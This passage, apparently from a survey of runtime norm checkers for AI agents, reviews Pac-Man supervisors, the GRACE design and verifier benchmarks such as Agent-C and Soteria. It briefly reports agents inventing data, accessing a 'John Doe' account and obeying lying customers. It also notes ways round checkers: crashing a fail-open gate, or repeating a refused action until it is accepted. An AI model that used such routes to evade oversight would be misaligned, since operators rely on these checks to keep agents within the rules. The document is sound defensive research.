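The added assumption defeats every rule that forbids the action. The supervisor keeps the action with the highest score. If several actions tie, the agent chooses among them by its Q values, so in the corridor Pac-Man eats the ghost he would have preferred anyway. The supervisor saves a report of the violation along with the state of the game.

Neufeld and colleagues took this idea from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian author who wrote about conflicting commands in the Vedas. Under his principle, the norm that conflicts with the fewest others takes priority. The score is easy to compute, but it weights every norm equally. Suppose a delivery robot can either knock a person over, which breaks one norm, or cross a lawn and ring a doorbell late at night, which breaks two. Other things being equal, knocking the person over scores better. The result also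 depends on how the rules are written, because splitting one norm into two doubles its influence. The emergency-landing software that Dennis and Fisher describe avoids this by ranking kinds of harm, but a person has to supply the ranking.

### What the Pac-Man games showed

The test maze is 20 by 11 squares and has 97 food pellets, a blue ghost, an orange ghost, and two power pellets that frighten the ghosts. The highest possible score is 2,170, or 1,370 if Pac-Man eats no ghosts.

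In 2021, Neufeld and colleagues ran six tests of 100 games each. Two used a "safe" policy, which had never learned to tell frightened ghosts from dangerous ones and avoided both. The other four used a "hungry" policy, which had learned to hunt frightened ghosts. In 2022, they trained the agents for longer and ran 1,000 games per test. The table shows the results for the hungry policy, where "vegan" bans eating any ghost and "vegetarian" bans eating the blue one.

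| Year and norm | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, no norm | 87% | 1,503.5 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 2021, vegan | 92% | 1,211.7 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2021, vegetarian | 94% | 1,413.8 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| 2021, vegetarian with danger zones | 87% | 1,336.2 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| 2022, no norm | 90.9% | 1,607.6 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 2022, vegan | 90.7% | 1,209.9 | 0.023 | 0.020 |

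The supervised vegan agent ate no ghosts in the 2021 test, but it ate about 43 in the larger test of 1,000 games. Without the supervisor, the agent ate about 1,740, so the supervisor still reduced the number by more than 97%. The best score in the supervised vegan games was 1,708. The maximum score with only one ghost eaten is 1,570, so Pac-Man must have eaten at least two ghosts in that game.

The supervisor hardly affected how often Pac-Man won. His average score fell by 398 points in the 2022 test, but about 339 of those were points for ghosts he no longer ate. He probably lost the rest by keeping his distance from them.

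Neufeld and colleagues used the violation reports to confirm that each violation was necessary, in the sense that no compliant move was left when it happened. But Pac-Man might have avoided a violation by turning around several moves earlier, and a supervisor that checks one move at a time has no basis for requiring that. A shield would help here because it looks further ahead.

The vegetarian tests revealed a different problem. If a ghost and a power pellet are on the same square, Pac-Man can eat both in one move. The ghost is not frightened until he eats the pellet, so before the move the supervisor has no fact scared(ghost) to trigger the rule. Neufeld and colleagues compare this to an agent that does something unethical "because it has no way of recognizing that it is unethical". The supervisor could not have predicted the violation, because it does not receive the positions of the power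 pellets.

Neufeld and colleagues studied the violation reports, which pointed to four places in the maze where Pac-Man might be unable to comply. They then added a norm that keeps him out of these places when a ghost is near. With this norm, he ate no blue ghosts, and they write that it completely eliminated violations. However, the earlier rate of 0.01 ghosts per game is one ghost in 100 games, and a drop from one ghost to none could easily be chance. There is a good logical case for the new norm, but the norm only works in this maze. Giving the supervisor the positions of the power pellets would be a more general solution.

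The reports are probably the most useful part of the design, because they show an engineer which facts the supervisor had when it failed. The norms are also separate from the agent, so Neufeld and colleagues could add the danger zones without retraining it. Researchers can also replace the reasoner. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* replaced SPINdle with a reasoner called DLV and kept the same game. In *Normative Narrator*, Neufeld and van Berkel (2026) use another reasoner as the basis for a module that explains the agent's behaviour. A supervisor can also punish the agent during training instead of filtering its moves, which in effect builds the norm into the agent.

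None of these supervisors tests for double effect. The hungry agent's Q function still ranks eating ghosts highly, and the supervisor works without that information. Dropping the conditions about intentions and means made it possible to attach a checker to this kind of agent, but it also prevents the checker from distinguishing between the two cars that hit the dog.

### GRACE, a hybrid with a human advisor

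Pac-Man never has more than five moves, so a supervisor can check them all before he chooses. But a language model can write a practically unlimited number of replies, and no program can list and filter them all in advance. To handle this, *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that first reasons about kinds of action and then checks the specific action. The design, GRACE ("Governor for Reason-Aligned Containment"), is a hybrid because it combines explicit logical rules with a learned agent.

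It has three modules and an outside advisor:

- **The moral module** applies logical rules to the situation and derives the permitted kinds of action, such as "report the danger".
- **The decision-making module** contains the AI agent. It proposes a concrete action, such as dialling a certain number, that should be of a permitted kind.
- **The guard** checks the proposed action and either lets it through or blocks it. It may also ask for another proposal or suggest one.
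- **The moral advisor** is a person, a committee or some other authority that reviews what the system did. An objection has to include what the system should have done instead, and why.

With o for the current observation, Φ for the set of permitted kinds of action and a′ for the proposal, each step runs as follows:

- Φ = MoralModule(o)
- a′ = DecisionModule(Φ, o)
- a = Guard(a′, Φ, o)

Each rule in the moral module expresses a reason by linking a type of fact to a kind of action, and a ranking determines which reason takes priority when two conflict. The advisor adds reasons case by case, whereas a SLEEC panel tries to collect the exceptions before the system goes into use. Jahn and colleagues think a complete list of rules can't be written for complicated settings such as therapy.

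### The therapy assistant

Their example is a hypothetical therapy assistant based on a language model. They stress that they are not recommending such a product. It starts with two rules:

- δ1: if a piece of information is private, protect it.
- δ2: if the patient expresses an explicit wish, follow it.

The second rule outranks the first, so a patient can ask the assistant to share something private.

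A depressed patient then writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The moral module classifies the patient's location as private. The message contains no explicit wish, so only δ1 applies, and it permits only actions that protect the location. The assistant can't alert anyone effectively without revealing where the patient is, and in the example it does nothing. The guard approves this because doing nothing doesn't reveal the location.

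The advisor objects that the assistant should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable. The moral module finds that it has no such rule and adds one:

- δ3: if harm is foreseeable, report it.

The new rule has to outrank every rule that applied in the case the advisor criticised. Only δ1 applied, so the module adds the ranking δ3 > δ1. If another patient sends the same message, the duty to report defeats the duty to protect the location.

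In the next scenario, the message also asks the assistant not to intervene, so all three rules apply. δ3 still defeats δ1, but it also conflicts with δ2, the rule about the patient's wishes, and nobody has ranked these two. The moral module therefore permits both reporting the danger and respecting the wish, and leaves the choice to the language model. Jahn and colleagues suppose that it decides to make a call, since this fits its purpose as a therapy assistant. The guard checks the number and might reject the call if it isn't an emergency number.

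But the guard would also have approved if the model had decided to respect the wish and do nothing. A few extra words from the patient turn a duty to report into an option. In the most serious case in the example, the outcome depends on the judgement of the learned agent that the design is supposed to constrain.

If the advisor objected again, the module could add δ3 > δ2, and the assistant would then report foreseeable harm whatever the patient wanted. Taken literally, this ranking would make the assistant report that a patient had started smoking again, even if the patient asked it to keep that private. Somebody would need to define how serious and how likely a harm has to be before the assistant reports it, because a ranking between two general rules doesn't set those thresholds.

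The example also shows a limitation of learning from objections. The advisor corrects the rule only after the assistant has failed the first patient. Even under the original rules, a real language model might have done better by urging the patient to call a crisis line without revealing anything, but neither the moral module nor the guard required it to do so.

Jahn and colleagues' definition of the guard's test also has a gap. The guard approves an action if it belongs to at least one permitted kind. This makes sense when the kinds are alternatives, like reporting the danger and respecting the wish. But if a patient has mentioned their address and asked not to talk about their family, the system has two compatible duties: to keep the address private and to avoid the subject of family. If the moral module lists these separately, a reply that brings up the family but keeps the address private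 would pass, because it belongs to one permitted kind. Jahn and colleagues presumably want both duties to hold. An implementation would have to combine compatible duties into one requirement and treat only conflicting ones as alternatives.

### Does GRACE leave the agent unchanged?

The caption of GRACE's diagram says that the design works "without modifying the encapsulated core agent", but the main text describes the decision-making module as "an adapted version of the core agent" with added components that use the moral module's output. This difference is important for anyone who wants to attach a layer to an existing system.

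An operator can add the permitted kinds of action to a language model's instructions as text, without changing the network. An agent that learned to play a game from positions and scores has no input for "protect the patient's privacy", so it would need a new input and more training. The operator could instead leave the agent unchanged and rely on the guard to reject unsuitable proposals, but without information about what is permitted, the agent might need many attempts to propose an acceptable action.

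Jahn and colleagues report no measurements. They describe the therapy case as an illustration and plan to evaluate the design later, including how much it slows the agent down, how reliably the agent follows the norms, and whether it can learn from real human advisors. They also mention two companion programs by co-author Dargasz: rbama, which applies GRACE to reinforcement learning, and guardiance, which applies it to language models. They say these programs show that the approach is feasible, but give no figures from either. The case for GRACE therefore rests on its design, whereas the normative supervisor has been tested in several thousand games.

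### From raw inputs to moral descriptions

Before any of these systems can reason about norms, something has to turn positions, pixels or text into statements such as "the ghost is frightened" or "the patient is in danger". If a statement is missing or false, the prover can reach the wrong conclusion even though it reasons correctly.

In Pac-Man this step takes little work, because the game stores the exact position and condition of every ghost. It still caused one of the known failures, because nobody had included the power pellets. The definition of "in range" also varies. The 2021 paper counts ghosts at most one square from Pac-Man's next position, while the 2022 paper mentions only those exactly one square away. Read literally, the 2022 definition leaves out a ghost on the square Pac-Man is about to enter. This is probably just loose wording, but a programmer who followed it would build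 a supervisor that fails to detect the most obvious way of eating a ghost.

Outside a game, the facts usually come from the agent's own perception. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that in more complex settings the supervisor's accuracy will depend on how well the agent recognises the relevant features of its surroundings. If a robot mistakes a child for a cardboard box, it will report a box, and the supervisor will allow the robot to push it aside. The supervisor therefore provides little protection against mistakes in perception unless it has its own sensor or classifier.

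The therapy assistant has to decide whether a message makes harm foreseeable. One patient may say that work is killing them without meaning it literally, while another may only hint at a plan to do harm. Jahn and colleagues allow neural networks to help interpret what the system observes, and use logical rules to determine what follows. That seems unavoidable with ordinary language, but whether the duty to report arises then depends on a learned program, which can be wrong.

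Actions also need a description. Jahn and colleagues cite the philosopher Donald Davidson, who pointed out that the same movement can be described as moving a finger, pulling a trigger or committing murder. Norms are usually about actions described in terms like "committing murder", while machines carry out actions described in terms like "moving a finger". For example, a program can easily check whether a phone number is on a list of emergency numbers, but dialling it only counts as reporting the danger if somebody answers and understands the message. The guard has to decide before the call. Jahn and colleagues accept that in some settings it can only estimate how likely an action is to turn out to be of the permitted kind.

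An engineer can test the translation separately from the rules by collecting situations or messages that people have labelled and counting how often the program describes them wrongly. The engineer should count false detections and missed detections separately because their consequences can differ. If the program wrongly labels a calm ghost as frightened, Pac-Man takes a detour. If it fails to recognise a patient's plan to hurt themselves, no rule about harm applies, so the guard does not intervene and no violation report records the error.

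## What happens after the checker refuses an action

When a checker refuses an action, the task remains unfinished. The airline customer still wants a refund, and a robot barred from one path still needs another route, so the builder has to decide what the system does next. If the checker only blocks actions, the system can keep repeating the same forbidden request until it runs out of time.

### The possible responses

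The simplest response is for the host to end the task or tell the user that it cannot continue. This is often the right result for a request that nobody should fulfil. But stopping can be dangerous, as it would be for a car on a motorway. It can also leave a job half done, for example when an agent has cancelled the old flight but is not allowed to book the new one.

The checker can replace a refused action with another one, as a shield does for a learned agent. The builder then has to know a safe action in advance. That may be possible for a vehicle, but a customer-service agent has few actions that are safe in every conversation, apart from handing the customer over to a person.

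When a checker refuses an action, a language-model agent usually receives a reason and tries again. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a customer claims to have booked a flight ten hours ago and demands a full refund. The agent prepares the refund, but the verifier refuses it because the record shows an older booking with a basic fare and no insurance. The agent then explains the rule, and when the customer insists, it transfers the conversation to a human.

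A retry is enough when the agent has only skipped a step, such as checking the customer's identity. If the rest of the plan depended on the refused action, the host has to replan from that point.

Asking a person makes sense when the norm requires judgement or when only permission is missing, but the builder has to choose the right person. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a fraudulent customer who wants a refund sent to a PayPal account that did not pay for the order. That customer would confirm the transfer, so the agent has to ask a member of staff.

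The person also needs enough time and information to decide. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), describes a monitor called ProbGuard that predicted violations in driving scenarios up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms. An attentive driver could probably take over in that time, but someone who first had to read a long transcript could not.

### Failing open and failing closed

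The checker sometimes cannot reach a verdict because its code crashes, a database does not respond, or a theorem prover runs out of time. The builder must decide whether the layer then fails open, which lets the action go ahead, or fails closed, which blocks it. The builder faces the same choice when the host has used up its retries.

Reddy and colleagues' airline gates fail open, meaning that an action goes ahead if the gate checking it crashes. Anyone who can crash a gate, perhaps with an oddly formatted booking number, can therefore bypass the rule it enforces.

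Agent-C, which Kamath and colleagues built, fails closed. It discards a proposed call unless its solver finds within two minutes that the call complies with the rules. If the agent runs out of retries, an error message replaces the call. A checker that fails closed can stop all work when a database is down.

A layer can also combine the two. Before an agent starts, *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tries to prove that the agent's plan follows the rules. If it can't prove this completely, it lets the agent go ahead with the best plan it has. A separate monitor still checks every call and blocks those that break a rule.

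It seems sensible to decide separately for each kind of action what happens when the gate fails. If a gate crashes while an agent is looking up a flight schedule, letting the call through does little harm. A bank transfer is hard to reverse, so the layer should block it or ask a person. A robot arm that freezes above a patient may be dangerous, so the builder has to define a safe position and a way to reach it rather than just stopping the robot. The layer should always record the failure, because an operator could otherwise mistake a gate that crashes all day for one that finds nothing to refuse.

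### A language model as the verifier

Sah and colleagues tested how agents respond to refusals on τ-bench, a collection of simulated customer-service tasks. They ran 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks three times each for every combination of two models and three set-ups, for a total of 2,970 runs. The models, GPT-OSS-20B (2025) and GLM-4-9B (2024), are both small and have openly available weights.

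In the first, plain set-up, the model called tools directly. In the second set-up, called Triad, the same model also planned each step and verified its own proposed action. The third, Triad-Safety, gave the verifier an explicit list of the domain rules. After a refusal, the agent saw the reason and could propose something else, up to three times per turn. If the verifier refused the third proposal too, the program carried it out anyway.

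A run counted as a success if the final database was correct. A separate audit script checked for actions taken before an identity check, changes made without the customer's explicit confirmation, and invented data. A safe success is a success in which the script found none of these. Each cell in the table below gives the success rate, followed by the safe success rate.

| | Plain | Triad | Triad-Safety |
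|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 25.3% / 0.7% | 23.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 0.0% | 20.0% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 26.0% / 5.3% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 4.4% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

Safe success stayed under 5% in all but one case, but the verifier never reduced it. For GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, safe success rose from 0.7% to about 5%. Dantas and colleagues summarise the study as evidence that enforcement reduces safe success, which these numbers contradict. They rate the evidence for that claim "Very Low", partly because it comes from a single study.

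The "tax" in the title is mostly extra computation. The set-ups with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) and 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls. Some of this increase came from the added planning step, so verification alone adds less.

### Did the agents recover?

Sah and colleagues define the recovery rate as the share of runs with at least one refusal that still succeeded. They report rates from about 21% for GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks to nearly zero on retail tasks, and conclude that agents are bad at finding a permitted alternative.

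The near-zero figure covers only refusals classed as safety refusals, and GPT-OSS-20B had just three of those in retail. After its other retail refusals, about 17% of runs succeeded. The 21% on airline tasks is also close to the model's overall success rate there. These models failed most tasks anyway, and a refusal made little difference. Among all runs with a verifier, 21.3% succeeded with neither a refusal nor a tool error, and 18.7% succeeded with refusals but no tool errors.

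Runs with both a refusal and a tool error did worse (7.7%) than runs with only tool errors (13.1%). Dantas and colleagues hypothesize, but did not test, that a refusal puts a model in a situation that was rare in its training, so one mistake leads to more. Another possible explanation is that harder tasks produce more refusals and more tool errors.

Accepting third attempts hardly affected the success rates, because only 28 runs reached that point and one of them succeeded. In those runs, the verifier gave the same reason all three times, so more retries would probably not have helped. But in a real shop, accepting the third attempt would let an agent carry out a forbidden action by proposing it three times.

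### What the 94% means

The study's best-known result is that verification intercepted up to 94% of violations. Sah and colleagues describe this as a share of actions in their abstract and as a share of episodes in their introduction and conclusion. Their detailed definition counts individual proposals, so the figure is probably a share of actions. The difference is important because an agent could make 17 forbidden proposals in one episode and have 16 of them blocked, an interception rate of 94%, but still carry out one violation.

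The figure doesn't fit the audit even as a share of actions. The script found invented data in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's 1,035 retail runs, so at least 280 of the 345 runs in each set-up must have contained a violation that got through. If the verifier had caught 94% of such violations, it would have refused about 4,500 proposals in a single set-up. But the reported sequences of consecutive refusals imply that all the verifiers in the study together issued at most about 2,600 refusals. The verifier and the audit must have counted different things as violations.

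The audit may also have been too strict. Its category for invented data includes identifiers "not grounded in retrieved environment state". Taken literally, that covers an email address the customer typed into the chat. Some cases were real violations. When one customer declined to give personal details, GPT-OSS-20B looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop gave it access to an account. But Sah and colleagues present the refund conversation described earlier as a safe recovery. It came from GPT-OSS-20B with Triad-Safety on an airline task, and the results show no safe successes for that combination. Either the audit classed this run as a violation or the run was not part of the reported set.

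### Checks written as ordinary code

The results for the airline gates were much more encouraging. Reddy and colleagues ran 50 tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, five times each. With gpt-4o-mini (2024), success rose from 29.6% without gates to 42.0% with them. They then ran each task another 15 times with new random seeds and found almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. With the stronger gpt-5.2 (2025), success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. They did not replicate the gpt-5.2 result, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

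The gates also made gpt-4o-mini more consistent. The share of tasks it completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks on which a gate fired, where the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, the success rate rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be due to chance.

Whether a gate helps an agent succeed depends on the task. In one task, a customer lies about a booking to get a forbidden cancellation. The gate checks the booking record rather than the customer's story. Agents with gates succeeded in all 16 attempts, while no set-up without gates succeeded more than once in 16. In the other task, the gate repeatedly refused an action, but the agent kept returning to it and failed all five attempts.

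Reddy and colleagues also checked whether each refusal was correct by seeing whether a reference solution to the task contains the refused change. They did this for five candidate gates. Four were in the main test, and the "basic economy" gate was not.

| Gate | Refusals | Correct refusals | Precision | Change in success after removing the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible for cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 |
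| Record read before change | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 |

The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. It was written in ordinary code, which gives the same answer every time, so it kept repeating the same mistake. Because a gate returns a reason with each refusal, the agent may well have passed a false explanation on to the customer.

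The precision of the second gate is harder to judge because the audit can count a correct refusal as a mistake. This happens when the gate refuses a change that an agent attempts too early, but the reference solution contains the same change at a later step.

Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate produced nearly all of the improvement. But removing it from the set of five reduced success by only 2 points, which is hard to reconcile with a total gain of about 12. Removing the passenger gate, which made no errors, increased success by 4 points. Differences of this size may be mostly chance, or a correct refusal may still lead an agent to take wrong steps afterward.

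A gate can also prevent recovery by rejecting a corrected action. Reddy and colleagues added gates to eight retail tasks where the tools already enforce most of the rules, and success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. The drop could be due to chance, but they attribute most of it to a bug that made a gate reject corrected calls the tool would have accepted.

### Why the two studies differ

The two headline results are based on different measures. Reddy and colleagues checked only whether the final database was correct. By that measure, the verifier in the other study did no great harm either, since GPT-OSS-20B went from 22.7% to 23.3% on airline tasks. The figures under 5% come from that study's additional audit of the steps the agent took. Reddy and colleagues ran no such audit, so the agent may have skipped a confirmation or identity check in some of the runs they counted as successes.

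The rule that was broken also affects whether the agent has to recover for the run to succeed. If a gate blocks a forbidden cancellation, the booking stays as it should be, so the refusal can improve the success rate even if the agent then gives up. If a verifier blocks a legitimate change because the agent has not checked the customer's identity, the agent has to check it and propose the change again before the database is correct.

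The checkers also differ in quality. A gate looks up the fare in the database, whereas the verifier in the other study was the same small model that had proposed the action, so it could easily repeat the agent's mistake. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that their verifiers often confused tools for identifying a customer with tools that change data.

Tests of other language-model judges gave mixed results. Kamath and colleagues tested one called DynaGuard on retail tasks, with Qwen3-32B (2025) as the agent. The share of runs that completed the task within the rules fell from 25.5% to 9.6%, whereas AgentSpec, which uses fixed rules, raised it to 37.4%. In tests by He and colleagues on airline tasks, a judge from NeMo Guardrails reduced safe success for Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) from 30% to 24% but increased it for GPT-5.4-mini (2026) from 34% to 40%. A better judge might do better, but adding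 a second model call does not guarantee improvement.

Nobody has yet run both kinds of checker with the same model, tasks and audit, so how much each difference contributes is unknown.

### Constraining the next call

Agent-C intervenes while the model is still writing its tool call. An engineer writes the rules beforehand in a small formal language. One rule requires that the agent has successfully identified the customer before it opens an order, and that the order belongs to that customer.

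Agent-C adds each proposed call to the trace and passes the trace and the rules to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. The solver looks for a way to continue the run that satisfies every rule. If there is none, Agent-C goes back to the point where the model chose the tool and has it generate a different call. This requires access to the probabilities of the model's possible next words. Companies that sell access to closed models do not reveal all of these probabilities, so Agent-C has to request a completely new call from those models.

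Going back a few words seems to work better than prompting the model for a new call. With Qwen3-8B (2025) on retail tasks, it led to 42.1% safe success, compared with 36.5% when Agent-C prompted the model for a new call. It also reduced the average output per model run from about 600 tokens to 359.

Kamath and colleagues count only runs that complete the task and follow the rules, so their results are rates of safe success.

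| | Retail, no layer | Retail, Agent-C | Airline, no layer | Airline, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (2025) | 25.5% | 53.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 71.0% | 73.6% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 76.5% | 80.5% | 42.0% | 43.5% |

The stronger models gained much less, in retail at least because they already followed the rules in more than 90% of ordinary runs. Agent-C made a bigger difference when the customer was trying to cheat. In 17 adversarial retail scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of runs without a layer and in none with Agent-C. AgentSpec did better than Agent-C with Qwen3-32B on airline tasks, reaching 38.7%. Agent-C also increased Qwen3-32B's average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

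### Using a verified plan to recover

Agent-C can find a different tool call to make next, but that call may not help complete the task. Soteria tries to solve this by having the agent write a complete plan as a kind of flowchart, with tool calls and conditions that determine which branch to follow. The agent can use ready-made parts for standard procedures such as cancelling a booking.

A program verifier called Dafny then checks that every call meets the tool's requirements, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it follows the rules. For example, a plan that cancels a booking without first checking whether the customer has already flown fails the third check. When a plan fails, the agent receives an explanation and can repair the plan up to eight times. During the task, Soteria removes the branches that no longer apply and shows the agent the remaining steps. If the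 monitor blocks a call, the agent can look among them for an alternative.

He et al. compared Soteria with using no layer and with three other layers: AgentSpec, the NeMo judge and Agent Behavioral Contracts, which checks conditions before and after actions. They used 207 tasks from airline service, retail and Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer jobs involving files and documents. Each cell below gives the safe success rate with no layer, with the best of the three other layers, and with Soteria.

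| | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 34.0 / 50.0 / 60.0% | 20.2 / 19.3 / 35.1% | 2.3 / 2.3 / 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 28.0 / 36.0 / 62.0% | 34.2 / 38.6 / 45.6% | 2.3 / 0.0 / 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 30.0 / 26.0 / 70.0% | 31.6 / 29.8 / 56.1% | 4.7 / 2.3 / 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 52.0 / 56.0 / 88.0% | 46.5 / 38.6 / 90.4% | 11.6 / 9.3 / 18.6% |

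Soteria came first in every comparison, often by a wide margin. The strongest model in any of these studies is Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. It gained as much as the weaker models on the two customer-service benchmarks. None of the studies tested later flagship models.

He and colleagues conclude that improving safety need not reduce usefulness. Toolathlon is an exception. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 18.6% of its tasks with Soteria, compared with 30.2% without a safety layer if runs with violations are counted.

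He and colleagues also report that Soteria followed the rules in 100% of runs. High compliance is expected, because the monitor blocks calls using the same formal rules that determine whether a run complies. While auditing the results, they corrected some of these rules and added missing ones, which shows how easily a first version can be wrong.

It is also unclear how much the plan itself helps an agent recover. In a test on airline tasks, He and colleagues added Soteria's parts one at a time. GPT-5.4-mini's safe success rate rose from 44% with an unverified plan to 46% with verification, 50% with ready-made parts, and 60% with the monitor. Gemini 3 Flash's rates were 32%, 32%, 38% and 62%. The monitor brought the largest gain for both models, but the test did not include the monitor without a plan. If the plan has no other branch to follow after a refusal, the agent has to rely on its own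 reasoning. Dantas and colleagues list verified replanning, in which a system produces a new compliant section of the plan after a violation, as an open problem.

Checking a plan has one clear advantage over checking calls separately, because it can reveal missing steps. For example, a rule may require an agent to read a file back after writing it. If the agent doesn't, there is no forbidden call to block. Soteria can find the omission in the plan, and it checks again for unfinished duties at the end of the task.

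The additional planning costs money, especially in conversations, where Soteria writes a new plan after each message from the customer. For Claude Opus 4.6 on airline tasks, the average cost per task rose from $0.32 without a layer to $0.80 with Soteria. The cost per safe success, which is the average cost divided by the rate of safe success, rose from $0.61 to $0.90. On Toolathlon, which needs only one plan per task, the cost per safe success fell from $8.38 to $2.32.

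### Testing a layer

A builder can measure all this by running the same tasks with and without the layer. The tasks should include ordinary requests, requests the agent ought to refuse, and requests from customers who lie. They should differ from the tasks the builder used while writing the rules. Reddy and colleagues repeated their test with new random seeds but not new tasks, which they list as a weakness.

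Agents behave differently from run to run, so each task needs several runs. Somebody then has to label violations without relying on the checker's verdicts, and should read a sample of the runs. For run i of n, let Sᵢ be 1 if the final result is correct, Vᵢ be 1 if the run contains a violation, and Rᵢ be 1 if the checker refused at least one action. Each variable is 0 otherwise.

The following numbers are invented. They describe 100 runs without a layer and 100 with one, in which the agent proposed 460 allowed and 40 forbidden actions.

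| Measure | Formula | Without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe success | Σ Sᵢ(1 − Vᵢ) / n | 40% | 50% |
| Unsafe success | Σ SᵢVᵢ / n | 20% | 4% |
| Failure with a violation | Σ (1 − Sᵢ)Vᵢ / n | 10% | 2% |
| Recovery rate | Σ Sᵢ(1 − Vᵢ)Rᵢ / Σ Rᵢ | – | 12 / 30 = 40% |
| Violations caught | Forbidden actions refused / forbidden actions proposed | – | 33 / 40 = 83% |
| Benign refusals | Allowed actions refused / allowed actions proposed | – | 12 / 460 = 2.6% |
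| Precision, cancellation rule | Correct refusals / all refusals under the rule | – | 30 / 30 = 100% |
| Precision, baggage rule | Correct refusals / all refusals under the rule | – | 3 / 15 = 20% |
| Added cost | Tokens with the layer / tokens without it | 30,000 per run | 36,000 per run, or 1.2 times |

With the layer, safe success rises and violations fall from 30 runs to 6. Token use per safe success also drops slightly, from 75,000 to 72,000. Total success falls from 60% to 54%, so a builder who looked only at that number might remove the layer.

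The baggage rule produced all 12 wrong refusals, so the builder should repair or remove it first. This problem shows up in the precision of each rule but is easy to miss in the benign refusal rate, which is only 2.6% because most actions are unproblematic and allowed.

The recovery rate here counts only safe successes, unlike Sah and colleagues' rate. Because the layer tends to refuse actions on difficult tasks, the builder should compare the recovery rate with how often the agent safely completed the same tasks without the layer. If that was 10%, a recovery rate of 40% is good, but if it was 60%, the refusals are probably preventing the agent from completing some tasks safely.

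The builder can run two more tests with little effort. One is to replace the reasons for refusals with a bare "not allowed" in half of the runs, since nobody has measured how much of the benefit in the airline experiment came from the explanation rather than the block. The other is to make the checker fail on purpose by crashing a gate, delaying the database, and using up the retries. The log should record whether the layer let the action through or blocked it, and whether anybody received a warning.

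## What the layer can guarantee, compared with a software verifier

Tests can show how often a layer lets violations through on the tasks tested. The operator of a hospital robot would prefer a guarantee that the layer never lets one through. Software verifiers sometimes give programmers such guarantees, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their double-effect layer "akin to a (dynamic or static) software verifier".

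A static verifier examines a program before it runs and tries to prove that all its runs have some property. A dynamic verifier, also called a runtime verifier, checks a run as it happens. Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, recommends combining the two, because an agent that learns can develop goals and plans that nobody could check beforehand. She also points out that both kinds of verifier check only the behaviour that a designer has selected.

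### One action, every action, every situation

The layer works like a runtime verifier when it tests a single proposed action, as in the trolley runs. The verdict covers only that action at that moment, and the host may propose a forbidden action next.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also write down a stronger condition:

∀α, t: DDE(Γ, σ, a, α, t, H)

DDE stands for the whole double-effect test, so the formula requires agent a to pass that test for every action α and time t in situation σ. Read literally, this includes actions the agent would never choose, so the agent would fail merely because it could push someone onto the track. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord presumably mean only the actions the agent takes.

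A proof of this condition would resemble static verification, because it would cover the agent's behaviour in that situation before the agent acts. But Γ would have to describe how the agent forms its intentions at every later moment. An engineer who builds an agent in logic has such a description, but nobody has one for a neural network.

The situation σ is also fixed. When a programmer verifies a sorting function, the proof normally covers every list. The equivalent claim about an agent would be that it complies in every situation σ. Situations are formulas in this logic, and the version that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used can't quantify over formulas, so it can't express that claim. A layer that checks each situation as it arises doesn't need the claim, but without it the operator gets no assurance before the system goes into use.

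However, monitors with access to a program's text can enforce strictly more properties than static analysis can, according to a proof by Hamlen, Schneider and Morrisett cited in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* by Ligatti, Bauer and Walker. A monitor only has to recognise a violation when it is about to happen, whereas a static analyser has to decide in advance whether a program could ever break a rule. For many rules, no algorithm can decide this for every program.

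| | Static verifier | Runtime monitor | Double-effect layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | A property of the program | A property of each run | Four conditions, with values, prohibitions and a causal model |
| Access needed | The program's code or a model of it | Every relevant step, and a way to stop the program | The proposed action and the host's intentions |
| What a pass means | All runs comply, if the proof's assumptions are true | This run has complied so far | This action complies, if Γ is correct and the prover finished its work |
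| Typical false alarm | A correct program that the verifier can't prove correct | A harmless step under a rule stricter than intended | A harmless action that the prover can't clear, or a side effect it mistakes for a means |
| What remains unchecked | Behaviour outside the model or the specification | Steps that bypass the monitor | Actions that bypass the layer, and facts missing from Γ |

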